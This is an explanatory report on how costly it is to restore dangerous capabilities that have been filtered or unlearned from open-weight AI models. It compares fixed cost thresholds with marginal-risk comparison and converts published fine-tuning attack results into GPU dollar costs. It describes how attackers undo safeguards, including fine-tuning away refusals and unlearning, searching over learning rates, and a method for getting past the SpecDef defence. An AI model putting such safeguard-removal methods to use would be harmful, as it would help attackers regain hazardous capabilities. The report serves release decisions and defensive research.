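# When is a dangerous AI capability costly enough to restore? Fixed thresholds and comparison with the alternatives

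## Restoration cost and the two ways to judge it

An AI model that knows a great deal of virology, or that can find flaws in software, may help someone who is planning an attack. Developers therefore try to remove such dangerous capabilities before they release a model, or to keep the model from acquiring them at all. But they often release the model as files that anyone can download, and whoever has the files can train the model further to restore the missing capability. The restoration cost is the computing power, training data, skill and time this takes. Developers and regulators have to decide when that cost is high enough for a release to go ahead. They can compare it with a fixed minimum, or with what an attacker would need to get the same capability elsewhere. The two methods can give opposite answers about the same model.

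### Open weights, and what a developer can do before release

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine what text it produces for a given input. Training sets these numbers. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, and a program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. Developers call this long first stage pretraining. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller dataset, for instance to make the model better at legal questions or at Swahili.

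A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. It gives up those controls if it makes the model open-weight, which *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) defines as letting anyone freely download the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can modify such a model arbitrarily, use it without oversight and spread it irreversibly. Users can also switch off a filter that ships with the model, because it is a separate program. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that a developer can always release a closed model's weights later, but nobody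 can undo the release.

So any protection that is meant to last has to be in the weights. Refusal training, the most familiar method, rewards the model for declining dangerous requests until it does so by default, but the model still has the knowledge. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge by altering a finished model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) defines success as a model that behaves much like one retrained from scratch without those data. In data filtering, the developer deletes the dangerous material from the text before training, so the model never learns it directly. Models can still infer a good deal from related material that stayed in, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question how far a dangerous capability can develop from innocuous text.

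### Why a missing capability comes back

Testing a model with ordinary questions shows only its output, which refusal training and unlearning can change greatly while leaving most of what the model learnt in pretraining intact. Jain and colleagues (2023) describe the usual effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around capabilities that are still there, in a passage quoted at the head of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). An attacker who fine-tunes such a model doesn't have to teach it the subject again, only to get past the wrapper, which can take very little training.

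Yoon and colleagues describe a harmless case in which Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*. When Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on general descriptions of the characters, it reproduced the passage. The descriptions did not contain the passage, so the weights must still have held it after the unlearning.

Filtering removes dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. An attacker has to find that material and train the model on it, which is why O'Brien and colleagues expected a filtered model to be much harder to make dangerous. But the model still learns language, general science and the conventions of technical writing from the remaining data, so the attacker only has to supply what was filtered out. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language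 models*, conclude that filtering delays a capability, and that the data needed to regain it shrinks as models improve. If they are right, a developer cannot reuse last year's estimate of the restoration cost for this year's stronger model, even with the same filter.

### Why researchers report a cost

One way to assess unlearning is to check whether the capability is gone or only hidden. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) applies this test to image classifiers. If researchers can make the network recognise the forgotten class again by intervening on its internal features, the unlearning method suppressed the class rather than deleting it.

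Whether a capability has been removed or only suppressed is a reasonable question about a network, but the answer is of limited use to someone deciding on a release. "Suppressed" covers both a capability that an amateur could restore in an hour and one that would take a professional team a year. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a level in between, at which the developer has weakened the knowledge and raised the attacker's cost without shutting the attacker out. Since that level is already defined by cost, there seems little reason to sort models into three levels instead of reporting the cost itself.

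"Removed" has a different weakness, because a removed capability can still return quickly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves this for information in the technical sense, meaning the statistical dependence between a model and the harmful data or task. The paper constructs a toy model that holds no information about a task at release but masters it after one training update. Similarly, someone who speaks Spanish and Portuguese may know no Italian and still learn it much faster than a monolingual Finn. Rosati and colleagues do not conclude that filtering and unlearning are useless, since either may slow an attacker down. But the developer has to show this separately, because the absence of the information does not establish it.

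No method makes a capability permanently impossible to restore. Casper and colleagues argue that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a developer can at most hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Many researchers therefore report how much training an attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues measure their models' resistance in training steps (one step is one update of the weights) and in tokens of text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares filtering with unlearning by how much fine-tuning data it takes to bring a model back to its unfiltered performance. Steps and tokens can be converted into part of a price, but they leave out the labour of collecting the data and the wages of whoever runs the training.

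### The fixed test and the comparison test

That leaves the word "sufficiently". Three quantities are enough to state the disagreement about it.

- *R*, the restoration cost, is what an attacker must spend in compute, data, skill and time to bring a removed capability back to a stated level.
- *A*, the alternative cost, is what the same attacker would spend to get the same capability by the cheapest route that does not use this model.
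- *T*, the fixed threshold, is a minimum restoration cost that applies whatever the alternatives cost.

The fixed test asks whether *R* ≥ *T*. The comparison test asks whether *R* ≥ *A*.

Suppose that restoring a capability in an open-weight model costs $80,000, the cheapest other way to get that capability costs $50,000, and a regulator has set the threshold at $1 million. The model fails the fixed test by a wide margin, but it passes the comparison test because an attacker would save $30,000 by using the other method.

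The case for the comparison test rests on what the attacker pays. An attacker who knows both routes and can take either will take the cheaper one, and so pays the smaller of the two costs, min(*R*, *A*). In the table, *A* stays at $50,000 and *T* at $1 million while the developer improves the safeguard.

| Restoration cost *R* | Fixed test | Comparison test | What the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
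| $20,000 | fails | fails | $20,000 |
| $50,000 | fails | passes | $50,000 |
| $80,000 | fails | passes | $50,000 |
| $1,000,000 | passes | passes | $50,000 |

Each dollar the developer adds to *R* raises the attacker's cost by a dollar until *R* reaches $50,000, after which further increases have no effect. Raising *R* from $80,000 to $1 million would therefore satisfy the regulator without raising this attacker's cost. Without the model the attacker pays *A*, and with it min(*R*, *A*), so the release saves the attacker *A* − *R* when *R* is below *A* and nothing otherwise. The comparison test is whether the release makes the capability any cheaper for this attacker.

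The fixed test instead checks whether attackers can get the capability through this model for less than *T*. Passing it does not guarantee that they must spend *T*, because *A* would also have to be at least *T*. It does ensure that anyone with less than a million dollars cannot get the capability through this model, regardless of what happens to the other routes. If the $50,000 route closes next year and the next cheapest costs $2 million, attackers will still need only $80,000, because they can use the open model.

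The two tests have different results whenever *R* lies between *A* and *T*, and either test can be the stricter one. In the example, the alternative is cheap, so the comparison test is more lenient. For a capability that is very hard to get anywhere else, *A* may be far above *T*, and a model can then pass the threshold test while still being the cheapest source of that capability.

*R* and *A* vary between attackers, though the discussion so far has assumed a single one. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who do not alter weights and rely on tools others have made; skilled developers with a single machine and public fine-tuning software; professional teams; and well-resourced actors with resources similar to a model developer's. A professional team may be able to restore a capability for a sum that would not be enough for an ordinary user. The smaller of *R* and *A* therefore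 has to be worked out for each group, and a model might pass the comparison test for one group and fail it for another.

A harder problem is that the groups also affect one another. Tse and colleagues note that a capable team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. The $80,000 is spent only once, and *R* then falls for everyone else to roughly the cost of a download and the hardware to run the model. With a hired expert, each new attacker has to pay again. Comparing the two costs at the moment of release can therefore make the model look safer than it is, unless *R* accounts for the chance that somebody else will pay to restore the capability and share the result.

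### Marginal risk and the four alternatives

The comparison test applies the wider idea of marginal risk to cost. The original *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk as the added risk of releasing AI openly compared with the risk from existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) builds a framework for assessing misuse around this idea. It takes the situation without the release as the baseline and considers the risk the release adds, rather than the total risk once the model is out. Researchers often measure marginal risk with uplift studies, which test how much better people do at a task with the model than with the baseline resources.

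Comparing a model with the alternatives helps keep the response proportionate to the risk it adds. If an open model only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere, Tse and colleagues reason, its net added risk is minimal. But the *International AI Safety Report* says that companies or regulators must first settle on a stable level of tolerable risk against which to compare this marginal risk. A fixed threshold on restoration cost is one way to set that level, although the report discusses risk in general and does not propose a sum of money.

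To apply the comparison test one has to put a price on *A*, and four alternatives are the obvious candidates.

- *Another model.* The attacker might use a closed model through its provider's service, or a different open-weight model that has the capability already or gives it up more cheaply.
- *Web search.* Access costs next to nothing, so the price is mostly the attacker's time and the skill to tell good information from bad.
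- *Hired experts.* The attacker pays someone who already has the knowledge, and takes the risk that the expert refuses or reports the approach.
- *Training from scratch.* The attacker builds a model with the capability and needs nobody's weights. Henderson and colleagues took this as their yardstick in 2023 when they proposed "blocking" harmful tasks in a model.

Since *A* is the cost of the cheapest route, the most expensive of these hardly matters so long as a cheaper one delivers the same thing. A developer therefore need only point to one alternative that costs no more than *R* to pass the comparison test, whereas a critic has to establish that every alternative costs more than *R* to show that a model fails.

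The result therefore depends heavily on whether the one cheap alternative really gives the attacker the same capability at the same level. Web search may provide the facts but not the help a model would give when something goes wrong, in which case its low cost is not the cost of the same capability. The result also depends on the baseline. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, leaving the attacker with search engines, books and people, while a post-AI baseline includes the most capable systems already available. Adding alternatives can lower the cost of the cheapest one but never raise it, so *A* on a post-AI baseline is at most what it is on a pre-AI baseline. A model that passes the comparison test on a pre-AI baseline will therefore also pass on a post-AI baseline, but one that passes on a post-AI baseline may fail on a pre-AI baseline.

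## Measuring what it costs to restore the capability

Both tests require a value for *R*, which researchers measure by acting as the attacker. They fine-tune a protected model until the capability returns, then add up the resources they used. Before starting, they must specify the capability, the score that counts as restoring it, and the resources the imagined attacker has. Afterwards, they should report everything they used, including on failed runs. These choices can change the result more than the safeguard does, so readers need to know them to interpret a restoration cost.

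### What counts as restored

Nobody can responsibly test whether a restored model helps someone build a weapon, so researchers measure a harmless proxy. For biology they usually use WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to be close to weapons work without being dangerous. A model can beat chance on it without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Three other language models all got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right without seeing the question. Fine-tuning could therefore raise a model's score by teaching it how such tests are written, which a careless tester would mistake for restored knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 questions from one version of their test. On the remaining 868, their unfiltered model scored 43%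 and the strongly filtered one 35%, leaving a gap of about eight points for an attacker to close.

O'Brien and colleagues could make that comparison because they had trained the same model with and without the filter. The unfiltered model's score is a good target for judging a safeguard, since it shows how much of the filter's effect an attack undoes, but it is a worse guide to danger. They stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the full test, and it was weaker than other open models of its size. An attacker who brings the filtered model back to that level has undone the filter but still has a model that is weak in biology.

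The alternative is a pass mark that is the same for every model, such as an expert's score. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted the training steps needed to pass 60% on WMDP-Bio. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, started at 48% with nothing removed and needed between 10 and 93 steps, depending on the settings. Even an unprotected model may therefore need training to reach the pass mark, and only the additional steps are due to the safeguard. At the setting where the unprotected model took 10 steps, a version treated with the unlearning method RMU took about 23. For a release decision, the pass mark seems the better target because it describes the capability the attacker ends up with. It also makes *R* higher, perhaps much higher if the mark is an expert's score.

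The cost also depends on which capability the tester picks. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, when they measured several capabilities on the same models. A protein language model trains on amino acid sequences much as an ordinary language model trains on text, by predicting hidden amino acids. The researchers trained models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out, and counted a capability as recovered at the first check where the model did at least as well as its unfiltered counterpart.

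For the largest model, recovering the ability to predict hidden amino acids took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations), while recovering the ability to predict how mutations affect a protein took only 4.8 to 7.1. The compute needed also depended on the kind of virus. In the 650-million-parameter model, recovery took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs for the proteins of human viruses on official biosecurity lists, and 4.1 to 4.6 for a group of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. Maiwald and colleagues base their headline figure on the second group, which a biosecurity regulator probably cares about least.

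An average score can also hide incomplete recovery on individual tests. After the full 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, the recovered models still scored below the unfiltered model on some mutation tests, by up to 0.136 on a correlation scale that runs to 1. They had also become slightly worse at non-viral proteins. Testers should state how much general ability the attacker may sacrifice, because a model that regains its virology knowledge but can no longer write a coherent paragraph is of little use.

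### The attacker and the attempts

O'Brien and colleagues ran their attack in about 17 hours on two H200s, graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia makes for data centres. Tse and colleagues' skilled developer with a single machine could do the same. However, O'Brien and colleagues made the attack easier by supplying a ready-made collection of 24,453 scientific papers, which they had also used to build the filter, so the attacker did not have to find any data.

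There were four runs, two that updated every weight and two that trained only a small set of added weights. Each run went through the papers twice, for 305 million tokens and close to 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, while several hundred steps or fewer could consistently undo earlier safeguards. This was the largest attack of its kind they knew of on an open-weight model with more than a billion parameters.

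It is less clear whether the 10,000 steps restored the capability. O'Brien and colleagues present the figure as the length of attack their models withstood, while Maiwald and colleagues cite it as the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover the lost performance. If the models had caught up with the unfiltered one by the end, the cost of those steps is the restoration cost. If they were still behind, restoring the capability by the same method would have cost more. Studies would avoid this ambiguity if they reported the score at every check and marked the point, if any, at which the model reached the target.

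Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, do specify that point. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in, they tested whether a developer can make restoration require more fine-tuning than filtering alone does. They filtered medical text out of the pretraining data, then added one step after every 50 ordinary training steps to push the model away from predicting some of the removed text. Their attacker fine-tuned the model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. At 1.03 billion parameters, the model trained with filtering alone reached that point after 0.10 million tokens, while the model with the added suppression steps needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. For their smallest model size, 113 million parameters, the ratio was only 3.

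The same experiment shows why testers have to run the attack to find out how much fine-tuning it takes, instead of inferring this from the model's scores at release. The filtered 1.03-billion-parameter model that Glarou and Jaggi had treated with RMU needed only 0.15 million tokens to recover, about a fourteenth of what the model with suppression during pretraining needed. Yet before any fine-tuning, the RMU model did worse on medical questions, which made RMU look like the stronger safeguard.

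The result also depends on how recovery is defined. Glarou and Jaggi kept fine-tuning their two largest models well after they had recovered on PubMed text, but the suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than the models they had only filtered. If they had defined recovery by performance on those questions, it might have taken considerably more than 2.09 million tokens.

How thoroughly the tester searches for good settings can matter more than any of this. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Rosati and colleagues attacked a range of published safeguards at five learning rates, with three repeats each. At the lowest rate, the RMU model was still below 60% after 510 steps, and so was the model protected by TAR, a method designed specifically to withstand fine-tuning. A tester who tried only that rate would have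 reported both safeguards as durable. At the next rate up, the RMU model passed 60% in 40 steps and the TAR model in 126. At the highest rate, they took about 23 and 66 steps.

Rosati and colleagues ran the same test on O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model. It lasted 510 steps at one learning rate. At a higher one, it passed 60%, more than the unfiltered model ever scored, after about 126 steps. Both counts are far below 10,000 steps, but step counts are hard to compare between studies because a step can contain few tokens or many, and the choice of fine-tuning data matters as well. O'Brien and colleagues also scored their attacks on versions of WMDP-Bio from which they had removed questions that reward guessing or don't suit the format. In Rosati and colleagues' own table, the filtered model lasted longer than the unlearned ones, so the ranking still holds, though the figure of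 10,000 looks much less secure.

For each model, Glarou and Jaggi give the attacker the learning rate and schedule that reach the target with the fewest tokens. This makes the comparison between safeguards fairer, but their token counts leave out the search for those settings, which a real attacker would also have to do. Developers can run such attacks on their own models before release, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to estimate its worst-case risks.

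### From tokens to dollars

Costs measured in tokens and steps must be converted to dollars before they can be compared with a fixed dollar threshold or an expert's fee. The conversion below is this report's own arithmetic, using the model and attack from O'Brien and colleagues and the prices from Maiwald and colleagues.

Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token: about 2 to make the prediction and 4 to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is therefore

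operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues' model has 6.86 billion parameters, and one attack used 305 million tokens, so

6 × 6.86 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 3.05 × 10<sup>8</sup> ≈ 1.26 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, or about 12.6 exaFLOPs.

An H100, another Nvidia data-centre GPU, can in theory do 989 trillion operations per second at the precision developers normally use for training. In practice it is slower, because it spends much of its time moving data. Maiwald and colleagues assume that it runs at 34% of the maximum, or about 336 trillion operations per second. At that speed the attack takes about 37,000 seconds, or a little over ten hours. They estimate a 2026 rental price of about $4 per H100-hour, so the attack costs about $41.

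Changing these assumptions does not change the result much. O'Brien and colleagues measured 56% of the maximum when they trained their models, but their set-up also needed 8.32 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, mainly because it repeated some calculations to save memory. With both figures, the attack takes just under nine hours and costs about $35. Maiwald and colleagues reach a similar estimate of $50. They assume that the 17 hours on two H200s covered all four of O'Brien and colleagues' runs, and allot about 10 GPU-hours, at $5 each, to a run that updates every weight.

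The table uses the same method for the other results. The author also calculated the dollar figures for Glarou and Jaggi and the token count for Maiwald and colleagues.

| Study and safeguard | Parameters | Fine-tuning tokens | GPU cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering | 6.9 billion | 305 million (length of the attack) | $35–50 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, filtering | 3 billion | 0.8–1.3 billion | $47–79 |
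| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | less than 1 cent |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million | about 4 cents |

DETER's twentyfold improvement raises the cost of restoring the capability from a fraction of a cent to about four cents. Glarou and Jaggi call these budgets small in absolute terms, and they aimed to compare methods at a size they could afford to train. But a multiple like "20 times" can't be used in either test without knowing the cost it multiplies.

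The wide gap between the rows also shows that little carries over from one study to another. The protein model has less than half the parameters of O'Brien and colleagues' model but used up to four times as many tokens. Glarou and Jaggi's models recovered with a tiny fraction of the tokens used by either. Part of the difference must come from the targets. Predicting PubMed text as well as a small unfiltered model does is probably far easier than matching a model trained on hundreds of thousands of viral proteins.

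All these models are small by current standards, so it matters how the compute needed for recovery changes with size. In the protein study it rose steeply, from 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs at 150 million parameters to 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. Larger models learned more from each step, but the filter had also set them back further, and on balance they needed more tokens to catch up. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by contrast, had found that in ordinary language models the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery fell as the models grew. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models also needed slightly fewer tokens as they grew, from 0.13 million at the smallest size to 0.10 million at the largest. The compute still rose about sevenfold, because each token takes more compute to process in a larger model.

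Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. As a rough estimate, if compute grew in proportion to size, the $47 to $79 for 3 billion parameters would become about $5,000 to $8,000 for 300 billion (author's arithmetic). A funded group could easily afford that, though it would deter a casual user. The estimate rests on one family of protein models with a single training run per size, and compute grew faster than size between the smaller models, so the true figure could be several times higher. It could also be lower if Marosi and Antal are right that stronger models need less data to regain a capability.

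### What the dollar figure leaves out

The GPU bill is only one part of *R*. A fuller account would be

cost of an attack = number of runs × GPU cost per run + data + labour,

where the number of runs includes the failures. Searching for settings turns out to be the cheapest of the missing items. If an attacker repeated Rosati and colleagues' search, five learning rates with three repeats each, on a model and attack the size of O'Brien and colleagues', the 15 runs would cost about $620 at $41 each (author's arithmetic).

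Training data can cost far more than compute. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and expertise to run thousands more for very little extra, and they expect good training data to become the bottleneck. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, according to their creators. That sum includes the tests and subjects other than biology, so it is not the cost of the 24,453 papers alone. O'Brien and colleagues guess that collecting suitable data could take tens of thousands of dollars, far more than even the 15 runs cost, and significant expert input. They add that data with real weapons content may be considerably harder to assemble than a harmless proxy, though nobody has established how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the results of fine-tuning on it.

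Maiwald and colleagues leave out the cost of finding and preparing sequences. They argue that this is reasonable for protein models, since most of the relevant sequences are in public databases, but warn that it may not be for other models. Two safeguards with the same GPU cost to undo can therefore have very different total restoration costs, depending on whether the missing data can be downloaded publicly or only a few specialists could assemble it. Developers deciding what to filter might consider which material would be hardest to replace.

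An attacker can sometimes restore a capability without the missing material, and filtering resists this better than methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. Circuit Breaking, which scrambles a trained model's processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on threat-related biology did not change. For Circuit Breaking, the data therefore costs almost nothing, and *R* is nearly all GPU cost for anyone who knows how to fine-tune.

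The protein models show that filtering does not guarantee this advantage. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, all of which the filter would have allowed. The model's predictions for viral proteins improved, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the filtered one still predicted less accurately.

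The studies measure labour costs least. Maiwald and colleagues note that some actors may currently lack the skill to fine-tune a language model, but they don't put a figure on it. One competent person's wages for a week would exceed any GPU bill in the table. Later attackers may not need the skill if somebody has shared a restored model. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

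### Why a measured cost is only an upper bound

*R* is the least that a given attacker must spend. A test measures what one team spent on one method. Call that amount *C*, and suppose that it includes data, labour and failed runs as well as GPUs. Then *R* can't be more than *C*, because the attacker could always copy what the team did. It can easily be less, since someone may know a better method:

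*R* ≤ *C*.

This holds only if *C* is complete. The $50 for O'Brien and colleagues' attack is an upper bound on *R* only if the attack did restore the capability, and only for an attacker who already has the papers and an engineer. The published figures are too low in that they omit the cost of data and labour, but they may also be too high because a cheaper attack may exist, and nothing suggests that these errors cancel out.

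A failed attack gives even less information. If a team spends $10,000 without restoring the capability, it has shown only that its own method does not work for that amount. Another team's method might work for $500. O'Brien and colleagues consider it likely that different attacks could draw unwanted information out of their models more effectively. They found that their filtered models could answer questions about threat-related biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer in it, and that none of the safeguards they tried, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning together with such passages. Maiwald and colleagues tested only fine-tuning of the whole model and also think that cheaper attacks plausibly exist.

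Rosati and colleagues provide the clearest example because they built a safeguard and then broke it. Their method, SpecDef, leaves a model's output practically unchanged but makes further training unstable. At sufficient strength, it blocked ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B at all five learning rates, because training ruined the model before it learned anything. Three more sophisticated training algorithms also failed. A tester who stopped there would have had good reason to report a very high restoration cost.

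But Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands the method can restore fast training by making the model larger, and that the resources this takes grow only in proportion to the added size. They tried this on a model with 360 million parameters before SpecDef was applied. Undoing the safeguard multiplied the size of the protected model by roughly four to ten, depending on the safeguard's strength. At the strongest setting, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, which an ordinary gaming computer can handle, and the time per step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The informed attacker thus needs a few times the normal resources to do what seemed impossible in the standard tests. Rosati and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind deter only attackers with little skill or money.

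Measurement can therefore show that a model fails the fixed test, but it cannot prove that a model passes. If *C* is below *T*, then *R* is below *T* as well, and the model fails. If *C* is above *T*, the model may pass, or the testers may have missed a cheaper attack. With a threshold of $1 million, a complete and successful attack for $30,000 would be enough to fail the model, but a report that several teams had spent $1 million without success would not prove that it passes. Such a report is stronger evidence when more teams have tried, particularly if they are independent of the developer, know exactly how the safeguard works and search widely over settings. Some doubt always remains, and a new method that appears after the release can increase it.

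In the comparison test, this problem affects both costs. The cost of the cheapest known alternative is also only an upper bound on *A*, because an attacker may know of a cheaper source. If an attack succeeds for $30,000 and the cheapest known alternative costs $50,000, that suggests the model fails the test but doesn't prove it, since the real *A* might be $20,000. Evaluators can be confident in the result only if they search as hard for cheap alternatives as for cheap attacks.

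## Comparing with training a model from scratch

Training from scratch is usually the most expensive of the four alternatives, but its cost is fairly easy to measure against that of restoration, because researchers can restore a capability in one network and train it from scratch in another, using the same data and machines. Restoration usually costs far less. The size of the difference depends on what "from scratch" means, and researchers use the phrase in at least three ways.

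### Random weights as the yardstick

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted to make harmful fine-tuning so difficult that an attacker "would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model". Starting from scratch here means taking a network of the same shape, setting its weights to random numbers and training it on the harmful task. This network has learned nothing beforehand, so any advantage the released model has over it must come from the developer's training.

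They define one measure for an attacker who is short of data and another for one who is short of computing power. The data measure is how much better the attacker does with the released model than with random weights, given the same *n* examples:

*E*<sub>data</sub>(*n*) = max *M*(*f*(θ, *D*<sub>n</sub>)) − max *M*(*f*(θ<sub>r</sub>, *D*<sub>n</sub>)).

Here θ is the released weights, θ<sub>r</sub> is random weights, and *D*<sub>n</sub> is a set of *n* examples of the harmful task. A fine-tuning procedure *f* is a choice of learning rate, batch size and so on, and *M* is the score of the model it produces. "Max" means that the attacker tries many procedures and keeps the best result, so a richer attacker can try more. If the attacker can use 100 examples to reach 85% accuracy with the released model and 60% with random weights, *E*<sub>data</sub> is 25 points. Henderson and colleagues average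 this over several values of *n*, and the ideal blocked model has an average of zero or less.

If data is plentiful, even random weights may reach a good score eventually, and the released model mainly saves the attacker computing power:

*E*<sub>compute</sub>(*p*) = *C*(θ<sub>r</sub>, *p*) − *C*(θ, *p*),

where *C* is the compute the attacker spends, including the search over procedures, to reach performance *p*. This is *A* − *R*, with compute as the only cost and training from scratch as the only alternative.

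Henderson and colleagues tested only the data measure, on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. Using a collection of professional biographies, they tried to keep the model good at identifying people's professions while blocking it from identifying their gender, a mild stand-in for a state picking out members of a minority. During training, their method, MLAC, repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forbidden task, then adjusts the original weights so that later copies will learn the task less well. The simulated attacker had 50 attempts to find good settings, and the researchers repeated this search six times. At every dataset size, the blocked model was about as bad at identifying gender as a network that had started from random weights. An older method that didn't simulate the attack during training had no apparent effect once the attacker had fine-tuned the model.

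Passing this comparison may mean little. With the original biographies, a model with random weights reached over 90% accuracy on gender after only ten examples, presumably because of words like "he" and "she". A pretrained model could hardly improve on that, so even an unprotected one would have come close to passing. Henderson and colleagues had to replace the pronouns with "they" and "their" to create an advantage worth blocking. When a harmful capability is very easy to train from scratch, any model does well in this comparison even though anyone could build the capability, whereas a fixed threshold would fail the same model.

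An attacker who has downloaded the weights can always replace them with random numbers and train from there. (Henderson and colleagues mention a milder version, in which the attacker resets part of the network.) *R* therefore can't exceed the cost of training from scratch, and a safeguard can at best make the two equal. If a regulator sets *T* above that cost, no safeguard can pass, unless the regulator decides that a model with its weights wiped no longer counts as the released model.

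### Two other meanings of "from scratch"

Unlearning, as described earlier, succeeds if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state this with *F* for the data to be forgotten and τ for a tolerance that the tester chooses:

distance(altered model, model retrained without *F*) ≤ τ.

A low score on the WMDP benchmark would not count as unlearning under a definition that requires comparison with a retrained model, because the score shows only that the model answers worse.

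The retrained model is a reference point for developers. An attacker has no reason to build it, because it lacks the capability. Data filtering produces the same model if the filter catches all of *F*. Such a model therefore meets this standard by construction, even if an attacker could add the missing knowledge in an afternoon.

*TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses "from scratch" in yet another sense. It compares fine-tuning attacks that remove a model's refusals with "instruction-tuning from scratch". Instruction tuning takes a base model, which has finished pretraining but only continues text, and trains it to follow requests. An attacker who did this without any safety training would get an assistant that had never learnt to refuse. Feng and colleagues list three published instruction-tuning projects, which took 500 H100-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,024 H100-hours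 for a 7-billion one and 2,560 hours on the older A100 for a 13-billion one. Their own attacks took 1.00 to 1.83 hours on the newer H200. They conclude that instruction tuning takes about 270 to 1,400 times as much compute.

The range is rough because it divides hours on one type of GPU by hours on another, and both ends use the longest attack. The lower end is the fairest comparison because it compares two 8-billion-parameter models. But even that ratio probably overstates the compute an attacker would need, because the three projects built general-purpose assistants using between 940,000 and 5 million examples, and someone with a single harmful purpose might need far fewer.

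More importantly, this kind of "from scratch" training skips pretraining, when the model acquires most of its knowledge. It requires a published base model that already has the dangerous capability. An attacker who takes this route is still using another model, even if they do the instruction tuning themselves.

Choosing a different one of these meanings can reverse the verdict. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model with about 300 million tokens, which Marosi and Antal put at 0.055% of the pretraining tokens, so pretraining took about 550 billion tokens. At the speed and rental price that gave $41 for the attack, pretraining would take about 18,700 GPU-hours and cost about $75,000, while 500 GPU-hours of instruction tuning would cost $2,000 (author's arithmetic). The table applies these prices to two imaginary models of about the same size.

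| What "from scratch" means | GPU cost to match | Model with *R* = $100 | Model with *R* = $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from random weights | $75,000 | fails | fails |
| Instruction-tuning an existing base model | $2,000 | fails | passes |
| Being as hard to restore as a model retrained without the dangerous data | $41 | passes | passes |

The $41 figure holds only if O'Brien and colleagues' attack restored the capability, which their results don't settle. But a developer who announces that a model is "as costly to misuse as starting from scratch" could mean any of the three rows, and the highest price is more than 1,800 times the lowest.

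All three figures leave out the cost of data, and including it narrows the gap between restoration and training from scratch, because the attacker needs the dangerous material either way. Suppose it costs $30,000 to collect, which is within the range that O'Brien and colleagues guessed. Restoration then costs about $30,000 and training from scratch about $105,000, so restoration costs nearly 30% as much instead of 0.05%. Studies that report shares of tokens or compute exaggerate the saving when data is the main expense.

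### How much of the work a filtered model has already done

A developer who filters the data might hope that the model would have to learn the dangerous subject from scratch, like a model with random weights. Marosi and Antal tested this by withholding skills from models of chess, Othello, bracket sequences, molecules written as text (SMILES notation) and ordinary web text. In most of their experiments, they left the text unchanged and switched off the training signal at the relevant places, so the model still received those passages as input but was not trained to predict them.

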